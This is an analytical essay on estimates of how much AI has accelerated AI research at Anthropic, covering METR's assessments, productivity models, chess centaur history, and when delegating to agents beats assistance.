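Three months earlier, Anthropic's August risk report had estimated that AI accelerated its research by a factor of less than two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

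Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for a measurement like this to detect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

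Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Whether it has depends partly on the comparison period. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR's 1.9 compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow stretch for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% above the average for that period, METR's figure would fall to about 1.6.

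### From eight times as much code to an uplift above 2

The index measures progress directly but provides little information about individual researchers. Thomas Kwa instead starts with individual output, using the eightfold rise in the code each Anthropic contributor merges. Kwa asks how much more productive contributors would be if the new code were as good and concise as the old.

Let c be the share of a researcher's time that went on coding before AI, and M the factor by which code output has risen. Kwa first uses what economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the value of a week's work is

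code^c × other work^(1 − c)

If AI helps only with code, the amount of other work stays the same and researcher uplift is M^c. Kwa sets c at one half, roughly the median answer from people he asked, so eight times the code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The same square-root rule gave METR's engineer, with documents and pieces of code, a gain of 1.41. The uplift is much less than eight because a researcher also needs ideas to test and time to interpret the results.

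The answer is sensitive to c, which Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift from eight times as much code |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 |
| 33% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 3.5 |

So uplift can exceed 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding. Ines spent a quarter of her time coding, so her uplift would not exceed 2.

Kwa then relaxes another assumption, about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. It is low for goods like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other, and high for goods like butter and margarine, which can replace each other. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in the best way, and calculates what would have to be true for them to produce eight times as much code.

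| σ | Speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes. If extra code is little use without other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, and they would put the time saved into the other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, a modest speedup is enough to produce the same increase, because researchers move most of their hours into coding. Kwa considers the top row implausible because Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on code in that case.

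If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.33 and 2.66.

### When more code is not more research

Kwa's argument is weaker if the new code differs from the old, and AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Adjusting for the central estimate reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold, and an uplift of 2.83 to 2.1. Kwa's version with important and unimportant code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

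Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters. Newer models would have to be far wordier than older ones to account for that rise, and Kwa's impression is that they aren't.

People may also write code that barely matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a whole statistical method redone for one sanity check. If, after the correction for length, half of Anthropic's code has no value, output has risen only 2.2 times and uplift is 1.5. Kwa's model allows for some loss of value as people write more, but it assumes they stop when their time would be better spent elsewhere. They may keep going because coding with AI is fun, or because they misjudge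 how much it helps, as the developers in the early-2025 trial did.

In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan described, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Up to 2.8 times the activity therefore led to 1.3 times the releases. If that relationship held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would yield about 1.7 times as much output, the same as in Kwa's model with coding at a quarter of the job. The comparison is loose, because merged code is further along than general coding activity, releases vary in size, and a laboratory may write code for experiments and never release it. Still, the study measured how extra coding translates into output, which Kwa had to assume.

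Kwa's figure rises from 2.83 to 3.22 if AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast. His central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his argument. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast, so accepting Kwa's argument doesn't require concluding that AI had doubled the pace by the second quarter of 2026.

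### From doubled progress back to the researchers

Cotra works backward from METR's finding that progress has doubled and asks how much faster researchers must have become to cause that.

The first step separates better methods from larger training runs. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so better methods must supply all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that they would have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The same range follows if methods used to supply between half and two thirds of progress. If they supplied half, for example, tripling their pace would double overall progress (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

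The second step is to calculate the labour uplift needed to make methods improve faster. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally, and therefore that progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. For methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, labour uplift has to be 4 to 9.

Lastly, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Several months of faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more work. With this adjustment, she estimates an uplift of perhaps 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

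An uplift of 10 in this sense would be like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would help less, because they would get in one another's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such an uplift by hiring any number of people.

Cotra's argument squares the estimated acceleration, so a small change in the estimate can make a large difference to the result. The next table varies only METR's estimate of the acceleration. Every row squares that estimate as Cotra does, assumes that methods previously supplied half of progress, and ignores the adjustment for harder ideas.

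| Acceleration | Basis | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | Main analysis | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | Highest alternative analysis | 23 |

If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration in the main analysis, the estimated uplift falls from 7.8 to 6. The estimate also depends on the weight given to labour relative to compute. To triple the pace at which methods improve, researchers need an uplift of 9 if labour and compute count equally, 7.4 with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, and almost 16 if that weight is 0.4. METR's index can't show which of these weights is right.

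Cotra finds it striking that 10 is so close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October they said that the most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. But Brinsa reports that this average came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. In METR's own survey in the spring, technical workers estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though they had weaker models and different jobs.

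The agreement is also weak evidence that the staff are right about an uplift of 12. On the assumptions behind the table, an uplift of 12 would speed up overall progress by a factor of 2.2. If the staff overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as METR's early-2025 developers did, their real uplift would be 8 and progress would speed up by a factor of 1.9. The index is not precise enough to distinguish these speedups, so a doubling of progress is consistent with either uplift.

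On the same assumptions, Kwa's estimated speedup of 2.83 would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.34. This is close to METR's 1.4 for all developers and well below Cotra's 1.9. Both Kwa's and Cotra's estimates could still be right, because Kwa's covers only coding agents and uses data from the second quarter, while Cotra's covers everything AI does for researchers and applies to October.

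### Would fourfold productivity have shown up in progress?

In the spring, the median respondent in Anthropic's staff poll estimated a fourfold gain in output with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed, without burning out. The speedup would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought such a gain very unlikely, and wrote that believing in it would make him expect advanced AI far sooner.

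A fourfold speedup is hard to reach under this definition. If AI made some tasks instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, those tasks must previously have taken up three quarters of the working week. A researcher who codes four times as fast might well answer "four" without meaning that their work as a whole had sped up that much.

A further reason for doubt is that Anthropic said in April, as Kwa notes, that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift would make software progress 2.1 times as fast, so either the staff or the formula was wrong. The conflict is much weaker if the overall pace also depends on training compute. If labour and compute have equal weights and methods supply half of progress, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast, which one could fairly call well short of a doubling.

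Another difficulty is that researchers who got a better assistant in March could not have put its benefits into a finished model by April. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to appear than improvements to later stages of training. So the lack of a visible doubling in the spring was weak evidence against a large uplift at the time.

METR's November findings make a fourfold uplift more believable than it was in April. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The forum user dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. On the assumptions above, a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by 1.5 times. But the match depends on AI having caused all of the extra progress, and on a trend estimated by eye. It does not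 show that the staff had judged their own productivity correctly in March.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that measures of how much faster people do their current work don't account for how AI changes what work a company does.

### Has computing power become the bottleneck?

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, Lorica reports, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis. One possible bottleneck is GPUs, which researchers at Anthropic might have to wait for if they are now several times as productive.

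Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the strong form of a view held by some economists is wrong, namely that when only one input to research grows faster, the other soon limits progress. Labour at Anthropic has in effect grown faster while compute growth has not sped up, yet progress has roughly doubled. Davidson adds that compute could still become a bottleneck at a somewhat higher uplift. The weight on labour in Greenblatt's formula may therefore fall as researchers get faster, and extrapolating with a constant 0.55 would then overstate future gains.

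Davidson's argument depends on AI being the main cause of the acceleration. Part of the acceleration may have come from progress getting easier for a time, for instance because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, opened up new ways to improve. Davidson points out that people who doubt that AI sped up the researchers should give more weight to this explanation, since something must have made progress faster. This explanation would also lower Cotra's estimate, because researchers would have needed less extra labour to double the pace.

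## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

Uplift figures don't show whether a person and an agent together do better than the agent alone, which starts to matter once agents can do a whole job by themselves. Chess players have been making this comparison for over twenty years. People still often cite the early results to argue that humans will keep adding something to machines, but the results have changed a lot since.

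### Kasparov and Topalov in León

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998 he tried playing with a computer's help, in a six-game match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. He called the format Advanced Chess. Each player had an hour per game and a PC with a chess engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves.

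The match ended 3–3. ChessBase's *A history of cheating in chess (4)* says Kasparov had just beaten Topalov 5–1 without computers. (Another record of that earlier match lists four games, all won by Kasparov.) Topalov used his engine well in defence, so the computers may have cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage, though six games are too few to be sure. No engine played alone, so the match couldn't test whether a person with an engine was stronger than an engine by itself. The Independent called the exercise "utterly futile" and said the only decent chess came in the play-off, which the two men played without computers.

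In 1999, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same format. The Independent described Anand as completely comfortable with chess software, while Karpov had little experience of operating a computer. Anand's skill with the software may have helped him win, but he might also have won without computers.

Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician at the University of Jena, provided better evidence that people could improve an engine. In his experiments, an amateur chose between moves that chess programs proposed. Althöfer reports that the amateur, though much weaker than the programs, could improve their play by more than a class, which usually means 200 rating points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% on average, counting a draw as half a win.

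### Two amateurs with three computers

In 2005 an online tournament called PAL/CSS Freestyle offered $20,000 in prizes and let entrants use any help they liked, including engines, databases and other people. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that Hydra, an engine running on special hardware with up to 32 processors, was eliminated before the quarter-finals. When four entrants were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

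Four days later, a team without a grandmaster won the tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), ZackS was Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and about 1400, using three ordinary PCs. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a partner rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated 1,000 points above the amateurs. Under the usual rating formula, a player facing such an opponent without computers would be expected to score about three points in a thousand games.

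The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then analysed different lines, and they compared the promising ones across engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions. They had also prepared their openings thoroughly, and Stephen had tested the opening that won the decisive game in hundreds of earlier games. At one point in that game, nearly every engine preferred a quiet pawn move, but the winners moved their queen because it made their opponent's only sensible plan harder.

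The amateurs' later results are less well known. By July 2007 they had played 65 rated freestyle games and ranked 33rd of 118 entrants, with a freestyle rating of 2616. Three grandmasters on the list were rated between 2560 and 2576, and another was rated 2657. The amateurs could therefore keep up with grandmasters who also had computers, and not just through luck in one final, but they weren't the best team over a longer period.

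### From a tournament to a general lesson

Kasparov wrote about the event in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books, February 2010). In the passage reproduced in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that such a team was also superior to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process.

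The tournament results fit this conclusion, but nobody had measured the quality of anyone's process, and Kasparov inferred that quality from who won. The winners gave as much credit to their opening preparation as to how they chose moves.

The economist Tyler Cowen brought the idea to a wider audience in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he summarised the book's claim that a person plus a computer is stronger than the computer alone, at least if the person knows what they are doing. As evidence, he cited data from Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, and said that human-computer pairs had played a striking share of the most accurate games ever.

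Regan's updated analysis, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, has more mixed results. It uses the engine Stockfish 4 to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants between 2005 and 2008 and about as many by engines alone. If the two groups were equally good, each should take about half of the top 100 places. Freestyle entrants took 85 when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's, but slightly fewer than half when they were ranked by average error size. Many of the engines' best results came from matches with more thinking time, which makes the comparison less fair to the teams. Still, the data didn't show a clear advantage for teams on every measure, even for the years when they were supposed to be dominant.

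Cowen was more cautious than many people who repeated the claim. His book said people might soon stop adding anything to the computer's play, and his November 2013 post discussed signs that this was already happening. Some players on a chess forum thought that people no longer helped in 90-minute games, although they still did in games with a day per move. Cowen noted that this needed more systematic testing. Yet in 2018 the writer James Bridle wrote that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer.

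### Engines enter by themselves

Entrants in freestyle tournaments could let an engine play unattended, so the results are a rough test of what a person added. Four engines playing alone reached the final of the second tournament, in 2006. Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half of the 112 entrants in a June 2007 tournament let their engines play automatically. One of these engines, Rybka running on 32 processors, came first with 6.5 points from eight games. Four of the ten qualifiers for the final relied on engines alone, and a fifth did so until it switched to playing as a team for the last three games.

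The teams recovered in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that teams took the top places and the 32-processor engine came sixth, with four points from nine games. The engine lost in the first round to a team that had prepared an opening trap. The trap depended on a sacrifice several moves ahead, which the engine detected only after its position was lost. But the fourth-place entrant played only two games as a team and left the rest to an engine, so even this result doesn't cleanly separate teams from engines playing alone.

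The best measurement comes from a 2014 tournament with 30 entrants and games of about 90 minutes a side. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, the organiser, Nickel (2014), counted all 96 games between teams and unattended engines in the first 18 of 29 rounds.

| Team's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
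| Both | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The teams played White more often than Black, which gave them an advantage because White moves first. With an equal number of games in each colour, they would have scored about 54%, equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points. If we treat the games as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 60%, so the teams may have had no advantage.

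Some of the gap could also come from equipment. A private engine running on unusually powerful computers played the teams in 30 of the 96 games, winning four, losing four and drawing 22. Nickel thinks the teams gained mostly from the opening and were barely superior when they came out of it without an advantage.

People had chosen the hardware and prepared the openings even for the unattended engines. So by 2014, playing alongside an engine (assistance) was at most slightly better at this speed than preparing it and leaving it to play (delegation).

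The team Intagrand won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). But Molina, who took part, argued in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) that reports had overlooked how much missed games and human blunders affected the standings. Finishing at the top required beating the weaker entrants regularly.

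Also in 2014, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best grandmasters, teamed up with an older version of Rybka and lost 1.5–0.5 to Stockfish alone, as *The Best Chess of 2014* describes. Two games are weak evidence, but his skill didn't make up for having the weaker engine. In 2017 an engine playing alone won another freestyle tournament, and the best human-computer team came third.

### Correspondence chess fills up with draws

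In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines. If people still add anything to an engine's play, it should be easier to see here than in faster games.

The best correspondence players used to win often. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. In the 32nd final, which began in 2020, 119 of the 136 games were draws. According to *32nd ICCF WC Statistics*, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and the other players won only four of their 120 games against each other. The champion, Jon Edwards, won two games, one of them because of a clerical error, as he explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

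The next final ended in August 2025 without anyone winning a game on the board. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, lists 126 draws and 10 wins, and all 10 wins came about because a former champion had died during the event. Ten players shared the title. By the time of Tani (2026), also titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws.

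Edwards says in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that nearly everyone at this level of correspondence chess has powerful computers and knows how to use them. He blames the Russian team's poor result at the correspondence Olympiad on a lack of such computers caused by sanctions. But three of the ten people who shared the 33rd world title were Russian, which weakens the case that hardware now matters more than the player.

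People may still contribute something despite the draws, but correspondence chess, like a benchmark that has become too easy, can no longer measure it. Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so a player who improves on an already excellent engine may still have no way to win. These finals also included no unattended engines to compare the players with.

### When it helps to override the engine

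A person changes the result only when the team plays a different move from the one the engine would have played alone. If the person always accepts the engine's choice, the team plays no better than the engine, and possibly worse because the person uses up time. Overriding the engine therefore pays if

share of overrides that are right × average gain > share that are wrong × average cost

Suppose a player uses an engine in 200 critical positions. The player corrects half of the engine's mistakes but wrongly rejects 10% of its correct moves. Each correction gains half a point and each wrong rejection loses half a point, which is the difference between a draw and a win or loss. The table shows the results for this player with two different engines.

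| | Weaker engine | Stronger engine |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's mistakes | 60 | 10 |
| Mistakes the player corrects | 30 | 5 |
| Good moves the player rejects | 14 | 19 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 68% | 21% |
| Effect on the score | +8 points | −7 points |

The player is equally good in both columns, but the stronger engine makes fewer mistakes, so the player has fewer chances to correct it and more chances to replace a good move with a bad one. With an engine that errs in one position in six, the player neither helps nor hurts on balance.

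The result also depends on how many points each override gains or loses. If a wrong rejection loses only a tenth of a point, because the player's alternative is usually almost as good, the 5 corrections outweigh the 19 wrong rejections, and the player adds 0.6 points even to the stronger engine's score (5 × 0.5 − 19 × 0.1).

An engine's mistakes also get harder to spot as the engine improves. Edwards gives an example from before engines used neural networks. The engines recommended castling and going into an endgame with an extra pawn, although that endgame was a certain draw. He moved a rook instead, which led to an endgame he could win, but the win was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. He thinks newer engines have removed most such chances, except perhaps in positions with fixed pawns, where a plan can take dozens of moves. Some players look for positions where two engines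 disagree. According to Cowen, as engines approach perfection, these players have to look deeper to find serious disagreements, and it becomes harder to know which engine to trust.

People can also do worse by trusting the engine too much. In the 2014 tournament, Erdogan Günes played a move that led to an equal endgame because several engines rated the alternative as no better than a draw. The alternative would have won, and his opponent's engine had found the win during the three and a half minutes Günes spent thinking.

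### The same pattern outside chess

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for similar effects in other kinds of work. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), they combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams did better than either partner when the person was stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Teams also did better on creative tasks than on decisions.

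The override argument predicts this difference between stronger and weaker partners, because a person who is better than the AI at a task is more likely to know when to reject its answer. In many decision tasks, the person accepts or rejects the AI's suggestion, much like a chess player with an engine. When people write or design something with AI, they can also keep the good parts of its draft and replace the rest.

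These results don't contradict the large gains that people report from using AI. Suppose a person gets 60% of cases right alone, the AI gets 80%, and together they get 75%. The AI has raised the person's accuracy by 15 percentage points, and the person has lowered the AI's by five. Uplift measures only the 15 points. It can keep growing after people have started to make the results worse than the AI's own, and a laboratory that tracked only uplift wouldn't notice. (The reverse also happens, as in *CentaurEval*, where developers with AI passed more tasks than either did alone.)

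The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI systems were much weaker than today's. Stronger systems could be the better partner on more tasks. They could also explain their answers better, which would help people judge when to overrule them.

### Will research go the same way?

The override argument also applies to a researcher who rejects an agent's plan. In chess, overrides became less useful even though the players hadn't got worse, and it was never obvious when they should stop relying on their own judgement. Cowen imagined someone who helps a program read medical scans and adds value for thirteen years, though doing so gets harder each year, until one day they no longer add any.

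avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes a prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years. A commenter objected that one can't generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have told people to generalise from chess in the first place. That is a fair criticism of anyone who used chess as reassurance while teams were winning and dismissed it once they weren't. It isn't evidence that other work will follow the same schedule, and ten years looks slightly short even for chess, where teams may still have had a small advantage 16 years after León.

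One reason for doubt is that chess has a fixed goal, while researchers have to decide which questions are worth answering. Kasparov said in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)* that any game covers only a very limited area of human intelligence. Even in correspondence chess, where engines are nearly perfect under the old scoring rules, people set the goal and decided that the rules needed changing. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a tournament to test new ones, introduced because about 98% of games in many events are now draws. A player who draws with more material left on the board gets three points and the opponent gets one.

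This argument applies less to research with a clear score, such as making a training script run faster, because the goal is about as fixed as in chess. Agents already do long stretches of this work alone.

A researcher may also know things that the agent doesn't, whereas a chess engine has complete information about the board. Suppose an agent proposes to reuse last month's training data, and Ines rejects the plan because she remembers that a faulty sensor corrupted half of it. She can be right without being better than the agent at designing experiments. This advantage would last longer than the chess player's, but it could shrink too. The agent wouldn't have proposed the plan if somebody had recorded the fault where it could read it.

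Chess also has a maximum score and only one move to choose at a time. When the engine's move is good enough to draw, the player has nothing useful to add. Research has no known maximum, and people and agents can work on different problems at once. A researcher who would only make an agent's experiments worse can still contribute elsewhere, as long as there is useful work the agents aren't doing.

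Slow results could keep people involved in research for longer, even if they aren't helping. An engine can play millions of practice games and learn from each result, while a research project may take months to show whether a decision was right. That makes it harder to train agents to choose well, and harder for researchers to find out that their own overrides have become harmful. Even in chess, 96 games against unattended engines weren't enough to tell whether the teams of 2014 had an advantage. If their true score was 54%, distinguishing it from 50% would have taken around 160 to 200 games, and few laboratories could run that many comparable projects both with and without a researcher's overrides.

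## When does delegation overtake assistance as the main source of speedup?

Ines can spend an hour working alongside an agent, or she can spend it giving tasks to agents and checking what they send back. If assistance makes her k times as fast, an hour of it produces k hours' worth of work, counted as the time the work would take without AI. A delegated task costs her s + v hours for instructions and checking. It produces h hours' worth of work if the agent succeeds, with probability p, and nothing if it fails. An hour of delegation therefore yields, on average,

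ph / (s + v)

hours' worth of finished work. Delegation is the better use of her time once this is greater than k.

If an agent completes a four-hour task half the time, each attempt produces an average of two hours' worth of work. If Ines spends 45 minutes on instructions and checking, delegation gives her a speedup of 2 / 0.75 = 2.7. For a 16-hour task with the same success rate and two hours of instructions and checking, the speedup is 8 / 2 = 4. She should delegate both tasks if assistance makes her twice as fast, but only the longer one if it makes her three times as fast.

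The expected-time formula gave a speedup of 1.45 for the same four-hour task because it includes the time to redo every failure by hand. Here Ines can drop a failed task and move on to another. If she has to redo failures but can use an assistant to do so, delegating takes her s + v + (1 − p)h/k hours per task on average, compared with h/k for using the assistant from the start. Delegating is faster exactly when ph / (s + v) is greater than k, so the crossover point is the same as when she can drop failures, but she gains less from delegating. With k = 2, the four-hour task takes her 1.75 hours instead of 2.

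A better model usually improves both assistance (raising k) and delegation (raising p), so delegation catches up only if its gains grow faster than those from assistance.

### How far a longer time horizon helps

The overhead in both examples fits a simple rule of 20 minutes plus about 6 minutes for every hour of task length. On METR's time horizon curve with a slope of 1, an agent with horizon T finishes an average of

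ph = hT / (h + T)

hours' worth of work per attempt. This is always less than T. Giving a 100-hour task to an agent with a 16-hour horizon produces less than 16 hours' worth of work on average, and Ines still has to check 100 hours' worth. With this overhead, the best tasks for such an agent take about seven hours.

If the overhead is a + ch, the best task length is √(aT/c), and the yield at that length is T / (√a + √(cT))². The table gives this yield for the overhead above and for slower checking that takes 27% of task time, as reviews did in GDPval.

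| Time horizon | Best yield, 6 minutes per task hour | Best yield, 16 minutes per task hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 16 hours | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 27 hours | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 200 hours | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| No limit | 9.6 | 3.7 |

In the middle column, the yield less than triples when the horizon becomes fifty times as long. The bottom row, 1/c, is the most any agent can yield if people keep checking its work at the same rate. With the slower checking, delegation would never overtake assistance that makes people four times as fast. Past a certain point, faster checking raises the yield more than a longer horizon does.

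Anthropic's staff already have more agent output than they can comfortably read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees now do what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. That time also belongs in s + v, although nobody would record it under a particular task.

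### Dependent tasks, scarce GPUs and work that stays with people

The yield formula assumes that Ines always has another task ready to delegate, but in research the next task often depends on the result of the last one. If an agent succeeds at each of five dependent steps 80% of the time, it completes all five without help only 33% of the time. Ines can check each step before the next begins, but she has to be available five times, and an agent that finishes a step at midnight waits until morning for her to check it.

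Limited computing power also restricts delegation. Suppose Ines works 40 hours a week, assistance doubles her speed, and her lab gives her enough GPU time for two attempts a week at the 16-hour tasks. Those attempts take four hours of her attention and yield 16 hours' worth of work. She spends the other 36 hours on assisted work, which yields 72 hours' worth. Delegation is twice as productive per hour of her attention, but it supplies only 18% of her output. It would supply half if she had enough GPU time for about seven attempts a week.

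A large laboratory may find it easier to run agents than to provide the training runs they request, which could be much scarcer. International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform.

Some of the work may also have to stay with people. Suppose AI can't help with 10 of the 40 hours that Ines's work would take without it, and assistance halves the time for the other 30, saving her 15 hours. If she can also delegate some of those 30 hours at a yield of 4, delegation saves more time than assistance once she hands over more than 12 of them. If she hands over all 30, the week's work takes 17.5 hours, an uplift of 2.3, and 10 of those hours are work AI can't help with.

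### Different work crosses over at different times

A laboratory won't have a single crossover date. The figures below are invented, but they show how far apart kinds of work can be.

| Work | h | p | s + v | Yield of delegation | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a training script faster | 16 | 80% | 1 | 12.8 | 2 |
| Fixing a bug in familiar code | 1 | 90% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Testing a vague new idea | 40 | 10% | 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

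The bug has the highest success rate, but Ines should still fix it with an assistant because the task is so short that delegating it would take more time than it saves.

OpenAI's success rates without human intervention, from the previous sections, allow a rough estimate. If delegating a task takes 20 minutes of a researcher's attention plus 6 minutes per task hour, a three-hour task yielded 1.1 hours' worth of work per hour of attention in March and 2.1 in October. For a six-hour task, the yield rose from 0.8 to 2.2. Delegation therefore overtook assistance on these tasks between March and October if assistance made OpenAI's researchers twice as fast, but had not done so by October if assistance made them three times as fast.

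Yields vary widely between types of task, which the averages don't show. If every task had taken three hours, the success rate for monitoring training runs (79%) would give a yield of 3.7, and the rate for inference and serving code (25%) would give 1.2. Both calculations depend on an assumed overhead that OpenAI hasn't measured, and they leave out failures that nobody noticed.

### METR's November update

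On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest measurements of what agents can do alone. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At this pace, horizons would reach 200 hours in about ten months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

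The 27-hour horizon was measured on new tasks, so it doesn't continue the earlier trend. On the earlier tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and doubling every 3.6 months from there would have given about 68 hours by November. The new figure is presumably lower because the new tasks are harder for their length.

The length of a time horizon is less certain than its rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the task times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Delegation would be affected less, with the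 best yield in the middle column above ranging from 4.1 to 6.4.

Measuring how long people take on very long tasks is hard. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported measured times for only 5 of the January suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) says the times in the new suite are also mostly estimates.

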